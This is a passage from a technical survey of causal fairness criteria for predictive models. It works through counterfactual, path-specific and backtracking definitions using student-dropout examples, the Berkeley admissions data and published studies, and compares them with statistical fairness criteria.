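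*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) gives a better estimate of how much fairness reduces accuracy on the same mathematics data. None of its models used earlier grades, and all predicted a student's average grade over the three periods. It measured unfairness as the difference between each student's actual and counterfactual predictions.

| Model | Unfairness | RMSE |
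|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.761 | 3.490 |
| Unaware | 0.250 | 3.482 |
| Fair | 0 | 3.509 |

Removing sex and its estimated effects raised the error by only about 0.5%, much less than the variation between test sets. These errors are not directly comparable with Kim and Kim's, because an average of three grades is a different target from the final grade. The small increase suggests that counterfactual fairness reduces accuracy only slightly when a school predicts outcomes before the first grades arrive. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Student Performance* (2014), the page that distributes the data, calls predictions without the earlier grades harder but much more useful.

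The two studies also differ on what gender affects. The 2022 paper used a different algorithm to estimate its graph and found only four descendants of sex: study time, going out, and weekday and weekend drinking. Its fair model could therefore use absences, free time, family support and paid classes. Kim and Kim's graph treats all of these as effects of gender. A model that is perfectly fair under the 2022 graph could therefore be unfair under Kim and Kim's, even though both graphs came from the same 395 students.

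## Which effects of race or sex count as unfair

Counterfactual fairness forbids every effect of the protected attribute on a prediction. Suppose women at a university choose nursing more often than men do, and few nursing students drop out. A model that uses students' subjects will give women lower dropout risk scores on average, and counterfactual fairness rules this out even if everyone chose their subject freely. Several researchers have proposed a narrower requirement that forbids only effects along unfair causal paths. A path is a chain of arrows in the causal graph, such as sex → subject → risk score.

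### Direct, indirect and total effects

An attribute has a direct effect on a prediction if the effect does not pass through any other variable in the graph. It has an indirect effect if it changes another variable, called a mediator, which then changes the prediction. In the example cohort, group membership affects the score model's predictions only indirectly, through the recorded score. Suppose the developers also added 5 percentage points to the risk of everyone in group B. The table shows the result for a student with an underlying preparation of 60.

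| Group given to the model | Recorded score | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60, as in group A | 30% |
| B | 60, as in group A | 35% |
| B | 50, as in group B | 45% |

Changing only the label raises the risk score by 5 points, which is the direct effect. Changing the recorded score as well adds another 10 points, which is the indirect effect. The total effect is 15 points.

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define these effects as averages over a population. Let *R*(*g*, *S*(*g*′)) be the risk score of a student labeled *g* whose recorded score is what it would have been in group *g*′. Then:

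direct effect = average of *R*(B, *S*(A)) − average of *R*(A, *S*(A))

indirect effect = average of *R*(B, *S*(B)) − average of *R*(B, *S*(A))

They cite a 1996 ruling in which an American appeals court held that the central question in an employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and everything else had been the same. That question is about the direct effect of race or sex.

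Indirect paths can also be unfair. In Nabi and Shpitser's example, a construction firm's hiring decision depends on applicants' gender, number of children and performance on a strength test. They consider it wrong for gender to affect hiring directly or through the number of children, but reasonable for it to do so through the strength test. They add that a strength test might be discriminatory for an accounting job.

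### Path-specific fairness

In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different only along the unfair paths. Kusner and colleagues had given a similar definition in the appendix to their original paper. If every path is unfair, the requirement becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out.

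Suppose that studying engineering adds 8 percentage points to a student's risk, and that group B students choose it more often. The school decides that the path through poorer schooling is unfair and the path through subject choice is fair. A group B engineering student with a recorded score of 50 has a risk of 48%. Chiappa and Gillam's method would correct the prediction in three steps:

1. Infer the student's background variables. Their preparation is 60.
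2. Recompute only the variables on the unfair path. The recorded score becomes 60, and the subject stays the same.
3. Predict from the corrected record. The risk is now 38%.

Full counterfactual fairness also requires changing the subject to the one the student would have chosen in group A. If that subject carried no extra risk, the prediction would be 30%.

Nabi and Shpitser instead train a model under a limit on the average unfair effect. They tried this on the COMPAS data, treating the direct path from race to predicted rearrest as unfair and the path through prior convictions as fair. Without the limit, being Black multiplied the predicted odds of rearrest by 1.3. Keeping that figure between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while leaving race out lowered it to 64.0%. Their method averages over the possible values of variables on the unfair paths, so it loses some of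 the information in each person's record.

Judging every path in a large causal graph is tedious. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, propose labeling variables instead. A resolving variable is one that race or sex influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. From what they call the skeptical viewpoint, every path from race or sex to the prediction is a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable. From the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name. The choice of viewpoint matters most for paths that nobody has thought about, because only the benevolent viewpoint allows them by default.

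### The Berkeley admissions case

Much of this work uses the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in fall 1973. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, report that the university admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. In 1975, Peter Bickel and two colleagues compared men and women within each department and found no significant difference. The published counts for the six largest departments illustrate this.

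| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| **All six** | **2,691** | **45%** | **1,835** | **30%** |

About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted nearly two-thirds of their applicants. If each department had admitted women at its rate for men, 30.2% of the women would have got in, compared with the 30.4% who did. On the usual causal graph, the average direct effect of sex is therefore close to zero, and nearly all of the 14-point gap comes from where people applied. However, opposite biases in different departments can cancel out in an average. Department A admitted women at a much higher rate than men,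 while C and E admitted them at slightly lower rates.

On the usual reading, only the direct effect would be unfair. Chiappa and Gillam say that the effect of gender through department choice is not unfair. Bickel and colleagues found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committees and blamed the gap on bias in the wider society.

The choice of department may reflect unfair treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, observe that society encourages more men than women to see mathematical fields as suitable careers, and consider this part of the problem that anti-discrimination law exists to address. Whether the path through department choice is acceptable depends partly on whose conduct is being judged. An admissions committee does not control who applies, but a university decides how many places each department has, and a school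 may have steered girls away from mathematics years earlier.

The statistician William Kruskal raised a different objection in an exchange with Bickel. Comparing men and women within a department can mislead if an unrecorded factor affects both where people apply and whether they get in. For example, women who apply to a technical department despite discouragement may be better prepared than the men who apply. Equal admission rates would then conceal discrimination against the women.

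Bhadane and colleagues tested what the data can establish when such hidden causes are possible. If sex has no direct effect on admission, then in every department:

larger share admitted + larger share rejected ≤ 1

The "larger share admitted" is the larger of two shares: the share of all male applicants who applied to that department and got in, and the same share for female applicants. The other term is calculated the same way for rejections. The sum is highest in department C, where it is 11% + 21% = 32%, so the data easily pass. Passing means only that some explanation without a direct effect fits the data. Bhadane and colleagues conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from these records.

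The data would have passed this test whatever admissions decisions the departments made, even if every department had admitted all its male applicants and rejected all its female ones. No department received applications from more than a third of the men or a third of the women, so the sum could never exceed two-thirds.

### Paths a school might accept in a dropout model

A school could accept an effect of race or sex that operates through subject choice, because some courses are riskier for anyone who takes them. This reason is weaker if counsellors steered some students toward those courses, or if the students' high schools did not offer the preparation needed for other courses.

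Differences due to study time seem easier to accept, because students have some control over how hard they work. But a student who has a job or looks after younger siblings has less time to study, and families may expect daughters to do more of this work than sons. A school might accept differences due to effort but reject those due to family duties, in which case it would need to record the two separately.

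Prior grades are harder to classify because they reflect knowledge, effort and any bias in the grading. A warning system can also hardly do without them. Paz (2026), in *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout*, studied 16,868 engineering students at an Argentine university who had reached their second term. Passing at most one subject by the end of that term raised the chance of dropping out within three years by an estimated 25 to 27 percentage points. Repeating the introductory algebra course for the first time raised it by about 13 points. These estimates assume that the records capture everything that affects both early progress and dropout.

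If Paz is right, early progress is a cause of dropout as well as a sign of it, so a support program has good reason to use early progress. The finding doesn't explain why one group makes less progress than another. A school might accept the path sex → study time → grade but reject the path sex → biased grading → grade. It would then have to estimate how much of the difference in grades comes from each path, because labeling grades as a whole "resolving" would accept both.

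Which effects count as unfair also depends on what the prediction is used for. Lower risk scores help group B students applying for admission but may keep them from getting a tutor, so a school could reasonably treat the effect of group membership through poorer schooling as unfair in one use and fair in the other.

### Whether race or sex can change on its own

All these definitions assume that it makes sense to change a person's race or sex in a causal model and keep other things fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that it does not:

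1. A causal graph treats sex as separate from its effects, such as choice of department. It assumes that one could alter any one of the mechanisms in the graph and leave the others as they were, which is known as modularity.
2. As a social category, sex partly consists of these supposed effects. Part of what it means to be a woman in our society is that people expect women to enter some fields rather than others.
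3. Changing what a category consists of changes the category.
4. Therefore, a graph cannot isolate the effect of sex by holding choice of department fixed, because sex would no longer mean what it means now.

They compare sex with religion. If attending Sunday Mass were merely an effect of being Catholic, all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue and Catholicism would otherwise stay the same. They also imagine an admissions officer who dislikes attached earlobes and rejects applicants who have them. This would be irrational, but it would not be wrong in the particular way that sex discrimination is, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. In their view, an analysis that ignores the social meaning of sex leaves out what makes sex discrimination wrong.

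Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race a counterfactual could rely on. If races do not exist, there is no race to change. If history and power relations create races, it is unclear what changing one person's race would involve. Changing race is most straightforward if race is a biological trait, but that theory is scientifically outdated. They also object that the comparison is vague. For example, someone might claim that an applicant called Nora would have been admitted if she had not been Latina. Checking this requires deciding whether a non-Latina Nora would have had the same neighborhood, school and first language, and the answer can depend on these decisions.

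The step from the third premise to the conclusion is weaker for a single student than for a whole society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one Catholic can stop going to Mass without changing what Catholicism is. In the same way, one student could have grown up in another group while the meaning of both groups stayed the same, and counterfactual fairness concerns only changes of this kind. This does not answer Kasirzadeh and Smart's question of which other facts would change with the student's group. A school can avoid some of this vagueness by specifying the change. In the example cohort, "if this student had been in group A" amounts to "if this student had had group A's schooling".

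### Changing what others perceive

Another reply is to change how other people perceive someone's group. Researchers have done this in real experiments by sending employers identical résumés under names that sound white or Black. Kilbertus and colleagues build a definition on the same idea. They leave race or sex alone and intervene on a proxy, *P*, such as a name. A model is free of proxy discrimination if its predictions have the same distribution whatever value the intervention gives the proxy:

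Pr(*R* given do(*P* = *p*)) = Pr(*R* given do(*P* = *p*′))

Here "do" means setting the proxy to a value from outside, as an experimenter does by changing the name on an application. If the proxy does not affect any other input, leaving it out of the model is enough. If it does, the model may need to include the proxy to cancel the proxy's influence through those inputs, much as the preparation model uses group membership to correct recorded scores.

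Kusner and colleagues also appealed to perceived race, but Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this approach because people do not agree on what they perceive race to be. This disagreement matters less when the proxy is as specific as a name. A greater limitation is that changing a name on a record does not undo years of poorer schooling. The score model flags twice as many students in group B, yet it would pass the test for any proxy that did not affect recorded scores.

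### Backtracking counterfactuals

A third reply changes the question. An ordinary counterfactual keeps a person's background conditions and overrides one of the causal laws, for example by setting group membership to A. A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the laws and asks what different background conditions would have led to a different result. von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, give the first general mathematical account of it. In their example, the laws are:

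*X* = *U*₁, *Y* = *X* + *U*₂, *Z* = *X* + *Y* + *U*₃

The *U*s are background conditions, and the observed values are *X* = 1, *Y* = 2 and *Z* = 2, so *U*₃ = −1. Suppose we want to know what *Z* would have been if *Y* had been 3. An ordinary counterfactual sets *Y* to 3 and leaves *X* at 1, so *Z* is 3. A backtracking counterfactual attributes the higher *Y* to different background conditions. If *U*₂ was higher, *X* is still 1 and *Z* is 3. If *U*₁ was higher, *X* is 2 and *Z* is 4. Other combinations give other answers, so the method requires a rule about which changes in background conditions are most plausible. Von Kügelgen and colleagues intend backtracking counterfactuals to complement ordinary ones, since the two suit different questions.

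Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, use it to define fairness without changing anyone's protected attribute. They ask what would have to be different about a person, while they stay in their actual group, for the decision to change. We can then compare people's opportunities to get a different decision, or the effort it would take. In the example cohort, a group A student avoids a flag with a preparation of 60, whereas a group B student needs 70. We can find this inequality without asking who the group B student would have been in group A.

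Like the decision about paths, choosing which characteristics count as part of a person's opportunity is a moral decision. Bynum and colleagues tested four predictors on the law-school data: one that used all the inputs, an unaware one, a counterfactually fair one and one that guessed at random. When they counted LSAT scores as part of students' opportunity, all four failed the fairness criterion. Since even random guessing failed, the criterion measures inequality that existed before the prediction, which changing the model cannot remove. Bynum and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from simulated hiring data, where fairness would require changing the process that gave the groups unequal qualifications.

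### Two graphs with opposite verdicts

Backtracking counterfactuals still require a causal model, so they remain open to a second objection, that a predictive model can be fair under one defensible causal graph and unfair under another, with nothing in the data to decide between the graphs. The argument is that fairness on a causal definition depends on which variables race or sex affects and by what route, but different graphs can produce the same data, and what people know about a school often leaves more than one graph defensible.

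Suppose a school accepts sex differences in study time but not in grading, and predicts dropout from study time alone. In one causal graph, sex affects study time and first grades, and study time affects first grades. In the other, sex still affects both, but first grades affect study time, because biased grading lowers some students' first grades and they respond by studying less. The model is fair under the first graph but unfair under the second, where some of the effect of sex on study time passes through the biased grades. Both graphs connect every pair of the three variables, so each can fit any data on them equally well.

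Hardt and colleagues used two hypothetical situations to show that statistical tests cannot always detect an unfair cause. Kilbertus and colleagues later used the same two situations to prove that this holds even when people agree on which variables are resolving. The two situations produce the same data only if some effects cancel exactly, but the study-time example does not require exact cancellation.

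Algorithms that estimate graphs from data do not remove the difficulty. *Causal Humility* (October 2026) ran three of them on a standard dataset of American adults' incomes. The resulting graphs differed in the number and direction of their arrows and in how they connected race and sex to salary. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) found that one algorithm, run on the same dataset, left several arrows without a direction. Two ways of completing the graph fit the data equally well but gave significantly different results when the researchers tested how leaving features out of a model changed its fairness.

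Better records can sometimes settle which graph is right. A school that measured study time before students received their first grades could rule out the second graph, because a later grade cannot affect earlier study. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) similarly suggests that combining algorithms with expert knowledge could be more reliable than using data alone.

Where doubt remains, an auditor can report how the verdict changes with the assumptions. The 2019 sensitivity analysis of the law-school data kept one graph and varied the strength of a hidden common cause. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* instead assumes there are no hidden common causes and varies the graph. It estimates graphs from many resampled versions of the data, keeps those consistent with what experts know, and gives a confidence interval for the model's unfairness across them.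 Either method could produce a narrow range that is wrong, because each relies on an assumption that only the other varies.

Developers can also require a model to be fair under several graphs at once. Russell and others proposed in 2017 that predictions should change by no more than a small amount, *ε*, under each candidate graph, and *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) describes how to combine several models into one fair prediction. Using several graphs protects students only if one of them is close to the truth, and each additional graph can leave the model with less information. For example, a predictor for the Portuguese mathematics students that avoided every effect of gender would have to drop everything that either of the two published graphs treats as one. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) reduces what developers need to know by estimating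 arrows between clusters of variables, such as study habits and grades, rather than between individual variables.

Even when the graph is clear, hidden causes can make the unfair effect impossible to calculate. Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the hidden causes, calculating upper and lower limits for the effect, or controlling a larger effect that includes it. The last option works only if the paths involved do not offset one another. They reject deleting arrows to make the calculation possible, because a model that is fair in the altered graph may not be fair to real people. *Causal Humility* recommends that auditors take similar care when reporting results, because finding no path from race to the outcome in one estimated graph is a much weaker result than showing that race has no effect.

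## Where the three notions agree and conflict

An auditor who wants to test one model against all three families of definitions needs more than the model's predictions.

| Family | What the auditor needs | What the auditor compares | What a fair model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Predictions and group labels, plus outcomes for every criterion except independence | Rates in two groups | Have equal flag rates, equal error rates or scores that mean the same in each group |
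| Similarity-based | Predictions and a similarity metric | Two students | Give them predictions no further apart than the students are |
| Causal | Students' records and a causal graph, usually with equations | A student and the same student in another group | Give both the same prediction, apart from any effects people accept as fair |

Statistical criteria are the easiest to check, but *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) points out that they protect only the average member of a group. Similarity-based and causal criteria protect each student, provided that the similarity metric or the causal graph is right.

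### One cohort, two models

The score model and the preparation model get nearly opposite results in the example cohort. The score model calculates risk from the recorded score, and the preparation model first adds ten points to every score in group B. Both flag students whose risk is 40% or more. The individual fairness rows apply to the models' risk scores, and the distance between two students is their difference in points divided by 100.

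| Test | Score model, A / B | Preparation model, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: share flagged | 25% / 50%, fails | 25% / 25%, passes |
| Separation: detection rate | 40% / 64%, fails | 40% / 36%, nearly passes |
| Separation: false-flag rate | 20% / 42%, fails | 20% / 19%, nearly passes |
| Calibration: dropout rate at a predicted risk of 30% | 30% / 30%, passes | 30% / 40%, fails |
| Individual fairness by recorded score | Passes | Fails |
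| Individual fairness by underlying preparation | Fails | Passes |
| Counterfactual fairness | Fails | Passes |

The preparation model fails the calibration test because it predicts the risk each group B student would have had with group A's schooling. It also treats two students with a recorded score of 60 differently, predicting a 30% risk for the one in group A and 20% for the one in group B, although both have a 30% chance of dropping out. The score model would flag the same students as the preparation model if its threshold for group B were 50%. A school could therefore get counterfactually fair flags by adjusting thresholds, without drawing a causal graph.

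No model could pass every test in the table. Calibration requires the two groups to have different average risks, but counterfactual fairness requires equal averages here because preparation is distributed identically in both groups. Only a model that gives all 800 students the same risk can pass both versions of individual fairness, because it must give the same risk to a group B student who scored 40, a group A student who scored 50, a group B student who scored 50, and so on up the scale.

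### What the gap in scores means

The conflict depends on what the ten-point gap in recorded scores represents. In the cohort, poorer schooling makes group B's students more likely to leave. If dropout instead depended only on underlying preparation, as in the earlier college-admissions example, each group would have 100 dropouts and the preparation model's risk estimates would be right for everyone. In both groups, the model would flag 25% of students, detect 40% of dropouts, wrongly flag 20% of those who stay, and have a precision of 40%. It would satisfy independence, separation, sufficiency, counterfactual fairness and individual fairness by preparation. The theorems about conflicts among statistical criteria would not apply, because the base rates would be equal.

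In that case, nothing would justify using the score model. It would overstate every group B student's risk by ten points and wrongly flag 43% of the group's students who stay.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, describe this kind of disagreement in general terms. They distinguish the "construct space", the qualities on which an institution would like to base a decision, from the "observed space", the data it can collect. A college may care about applicants' grit, for example, but have only a survey in which applicants rate themselves. By their definition, a decision procedure is fair if people who are close in the construct space get similar decisions. The college cannot see that space, so it has to make an assumption about how the data relate to it:

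- "What you see is what you get" means that the distance between any two people in the data is almost exactly their true distance, with an error of perhaps 0.01.
- "We're all equal", the worldview behind independence, means that the groups have similar abilities in the construct space, whatever the data show.

Friedler and colleagues argue that a college can guarantee fairness in their sense only under the first assumption, while methods for preventing discrimination between groups rely on the second. Dunkelau and Duong note that the assumptions contradict each other whenever the data contain a gap between groups.

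Either assumption can fit the example cohort. If the school wants to measure preparation, the recorded score distorts some distances between students in different groups by 0.10, ten times the error that Friedler and colleagues suggest. If it wants to measure the risk of dropping out, the score has no distortion. The school therefore has to decide what it wants to measure before it can say whether its data are accurate.

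Outcomes can help show whether a gap is a recording error. If group B's scores understated its preparation and dropout depended only on preparation, group B students would drop out less often than group A students with the same score. The difference would be ten percentage points at each of the three scores the groups share, usually large enough to distinguish from chance with 300 students from each group. The actual cohort has no such difference.

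This check assumes that the outcomes are accurate. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of two groups that reoffend equally often, but the police arrest one group more often for the same crime, so the recorded outcome is biased too. A college's dropout records could be biased in a similar way if it counts students who transfer elsewhere as dropouts and one group transfers more often.

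### Binns on individual and group fairness

Binns argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the two kinds of measure conflict only because people pair them with different assumptions. Suppose an employer adjusts a hiring model to interview more women, and a rejected man points to women with similar qualifications who got interviews. This looks like group fairness overriding individual fairness. According to Binns, the real question is whether the qualifications understate what the women can do or what they had to overcome. Each answer supports a measure of each kind:

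| Assumed cause of the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Similarity based on the raw data | Equal calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Similarity adjusted for group | Independence |

In Binns's example, a college concludes that adversity lowers the SAT scores of applicants from one group by an average of 100 points. It can express this conclusion by treating a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from the other, or by requiring equal admission rates.

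The example cohort fits this pattern. The score model passes both tests in the first row, and the preparation model passes both in the second. Counterfactual fairness belongs with the second row when every effect of group membership counts as unfair.

But Binns's two causes leave out the possibility that a gap is both unjust and real. Group B's students did not choose their poorer schooling, yet it makes them more likely to drop out. A college that believes this could reasonably use adjusted scores for admissions and unadjusted risks for student support, so agreeing on the cause of the gap does not settle which measure to use. Binns also accepts that the necessary assumptions are hard to establish and that people may reasonably question a decision-maker's right to make them.

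### How far individual fairness limits the gap between groups

Dwork and colleagues worked out exactly how much inequality between groups individual fairness allows. Their answer uses the earthmover distance, which is the smallest average distance that students in one group would have to move for their distribution to match the other group's. For any individually fair model:

gap between the groups' average chances of an outcome ≤ earthmover distance between the groups

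If each student in group A is paired with one in group B, individual fairness limits the difference in chances within each pair to the distance between the two students. The difference between the group averages therefore cannot exceed the average distance within pairs. The pairing with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit. Dwork and colleagues also proved that if no two students are more than 1 apart, the difference between the group averages equals this limit for some individually fair model.

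In the example cohort, moving every group B student up by ten points makes the two groups' recorded scores match, so the earthmover distance between them is 0.10 when score differences are divided by 100. The score model's average risk is 25% in group A and 35% in group B, and this gap of 10 percentage points is the largest that individual fairness allows at that distance. If students are compared by preparation instead, the groups already match and the distance is zero, so every model that is individually fair by that metric must give both groups the same average risk.

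The theorem may give students little protection, because its limit depends on the scale of the metric. If a difference of ten points counts as a distance of 1, the limit is also 1, which rules out nothing. The limit also applies only to predictions that meet the fairness condition, which a cutoff usually breaks. The score model's average risks differ by 10 percentage points, but applying a cutoff produces flag rates that differ by 25.

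A school might want to keep recorded score as its metric and still give the groups equal flag rates. In the cohort, the two groups have the same number of students at scores of 50, 60 and 70, but only group A has students at 80 and only group B has students at 40. Equal flag rates would therefore require the same chance of a flag at 40 as at 80. If higher scorers must never have a greater chance of a flag than lower scorers, all students must have the same chance, and the model becomes a lottery. Dwork and colleagues describe a similar problem in lending, where nearly all members of a small group have low credit scores.

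"Fairness Through Awareness" suggests two ways to resolve the conflict. One keeps the fairness condition within each group and relaxes it between groups. The other adjusts the metric so that the strongest members of one group count as similar to the strongest members of the other, on the view that unequal access to resources has left some people's potential undeveloped. In the cohort, this adjustment would mean comparing students by preparation instead of recorded score.

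### Is counterfactual fairness just independence?

The preparation model satisfies both counterfactual fairness and independence, also called demographic parity. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that the two criteria are basically equivalent. If they are right, a school could compare flag rates between groups without using a causal model.

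The first part of their argument is that counterfactual fairness implies independence. A counterfactually fair prediction depends only on background variables, such as preparation. If these have the same distribution in every group, so do the predictions. Bhadane and colleagues proved the same implication for the Berkeley admissions data, assuming no hidden common causes. Under that assumption, the gap between men's and women's admission rates is enough to show that admissions violated counterfactual fairness, even though the gap came almost entirely from which departments people applied to.

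Developers can also turn any model that satisfies independence into a counterfactually fair one. Rosenblatt and Witter do this by treating the model's prediction as the student's background variable. Group membership does not affect background variables, so changing a student's group does not change the prediction.

Rosenblatt and Witter's construction treats being flagged as a trait that each student would have had in either group. This is wrong for the careless model, which chooses the group B students it flags at random. Under that model, one of group B's best-prepared students has a 25% chance of being flagged but would have had no chance of it in group A.

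Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, makes this objection in general form. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, says that Rosenblatt and Witter mistake a mathematical construct for a real cause. The counterexample is a model that rates students by their position within their own group. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the average is 65 in group A and 55 in group B. A group B student who scored 65 is one standard deviation above the group's average and gets a rating of 1. The ratings have the same distribution in both groups, so the model satisfies independence.

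Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between the scores students would get in group A and group B. If the correlation is 1, the student would have scored 75 in group A and kept a rating of 1. If it is 0.5, students like this one would have averaged a rating of only 0.5 in group A, with wide variation. Each student grows up in only one group, so no one can determine the correlation from data.

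Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies independence in the simplest causal models, but not in general. Kusner and colleagues allow the background variables to differ between groups. For example, the model that uses the mother's race but protects only the student's could flag Black and white students at very different rates. Path-specific versions of the definition also have no simple link to independence, since they are designed to allow some group differences.

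Rosenblatt and Witter also report an experiment on the law-school data in which two simple methods for achieving independence outperformed three counterfactual ones on fairness, accuracy and speed. One of the three was meant to be Kusner and colleagues' Level 1 predictor but, as Silva points out, it left out only the protected attributes. It was therefore fairness through unawareness, and its failure is not evidence against counterfactual fairness.

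Silva has the stronger argument in this dispute. When the background variables do not differ between groups, comparing how often a model flags students in each group can reveal a violation of counterfactual fairness, but equal rates cannot show that the model is counterfactually fair.

### When a statistical test can stand in for a causal one

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) argue for a more limited conclusion, that counterfactual fairness can be equivalent to independence, separation or sufficiency, depending on how the data became biased. They tested this by adding each kind of bias to a dataset of American adults' incomes and training a counterfactually fair model on the result. The school examples in the table are illustrations, and the last three columns give the gap between groups on each criterion.

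| Source of bias | How it could arise in a school | Equivalent criterion | Independence gap | Separation gap | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Biased grading lowers one group's results but not its learning | Independence | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.816 |
| Selection by outcome | Records cover only students who visit an adviser, which depends on their group and on whether they are failing | Separation | 0.132 | 0.002 | 0.223 |
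| Selection by features | A college has records only of students it admitted, on the basis of group and test scores | Sufficiency | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

In each case the model almost exactly satisfied the criterion the theory predicts and violated the other two. A school that knew how its data became biased would therefore have a reason to choose one statistical criterion over another.

The experiment also supports Anthis and Veitch's view that fairness need not reduce accuracy. On the data with measurement error, the counterfactually fair model was right for 77.0% of people, compared with 82.8% for an ordinary model. On the original data without that error, the fair model was right for 82.0% and the ordinary one for 80.3%, because the ordinary model had learned the error.

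These equivalences depend on two strong assumptions. One is that group membership has no effect on the true outcome, which is false in the example cohort. The other, known as faithfulness, is that no effects cancel exactly. This assumption excludes the careless model, whose flag rates match only because someone chose the right number of students from group B.

Faithfulness is also a problem for Anthis and Veitch's suggestion that developers use existing group-fairness tools to achieve counterfactual fairness. A tool that adjusts a model until its flag rates match across groups may do so by making effects cancel, and the theorem then doesn't guarantee that the model is counterfactually fair.

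### Whether causal criteria make everyone worse off

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues argue that even with a perfectly accurate causal model, a college that enforces a causal fairness criterion will usually end up with a policy that it would reject, given its own goals.

They simulated 100,000 applicants to a college with room for half of them. A third belong to a disadvantaged group whose more limited educational opportunities lower their preparation and test scores. The simulation's equations imply average scores of about 51 in this group and 60 in the other. The college sees only each applicant's group and test score. Its decision-makers all want to admit students who will graduate. They place different weights on diversity, but none opposes it.

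The simulation covered counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and three criteria based on what would happen to applicants if the college admitted them. One of these three, counterfactual equalized odds, requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. Nilforoshan and colleagues found the best policy that satisfied each of the five criteria. In every case, another policy would have produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group, so every decision-maker would prefer it. The policies that satisfied the criteria were therefore "Pareto dominated", an economic term meaning that an alternative is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

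The results for counterfactual and path-specific fairness were the most extreme, because both required the college to admit applicants by lottery. The reasoning is as follows:

1. Take the applicant with the highest chance of admission.
2. This applicant might have had any of a range of test scores in the other group. Fairness requires their actual chance of admission to equal the average of the chances they might have had there.
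3. An average can equal the highest chance only if everything in it does, so everyone in the other group must have that chance too.
4. Every applicant in the first group must likewise have a chance equal to an average of chances in the other group, which are now all the same. Everyone therefore has the same chance.

If the college also recorded applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, a fair policy could distinguish between applicants by age but still not by test score.

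Step 2 assumes any score is possible in the other group. This assumption fails if group membership changes everyone's score by the same amount, as in the example cohort. Kusner and colleagues' Level 3 model of law students assumes similarly uniform effects, so it can be counterfactually fair without being a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such effects are rare in practice, and they are probably right, since poor schooling is unlikely to lower every student's score by exactly ten points.

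The difference between a uniform and a variable effect matters a great deal. Suppose a college admits half of the example cohort:

| Policy | Admitted from group B | Expected to stay, of 400 admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk by the score model, with ties broken by lot | 150 | 320 |
| Lowest risk by the preparation model | 200 | 320 |
| Lottery | 200 | 280 |
| Top 100 in group A and top 300 in group B | 300 | 300 |

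The preparation model is counterfactually fair and admits 50 more group B students than the score model, without reducing the number of graduates. No policy could produce more than 320 graduates. The lottery is also counterfactually fair, but the policy in the last row does better on both measures. If the harm from poor schooling varied so much that step 2 held, the lottery would be the only counterfactually fair option.

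### How general the result is

Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that the problem extends well beyond their simulation. They first show that any policy that is not dominated must set a threshold for each group and admit everyone above it. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one threshold determines the other, so a single fairness condition is enough to determine both. Counterfactual equalized odds imposes two conditions, one for applicants who would graduate and one for those who would not. A threshold policy can satisfy both only by coincidence, and a small change in the applicant pool would make it violate at least one of them.

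Similar arguments apply to path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, and to one of the other criteria. The least demanding criterion requires that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated. It is not always dominated, though it is in the simulation.

The result extends beyond causal definitions. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a version for ordinary separation. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) reuses their admissions model and finds that none of the undominated policies has equal precision across groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) identifies a related weakness in error rates. These rates depend on people far from the threshold, while the usual legal and economic ideas of fairness concern whether people close to it face the same standard.

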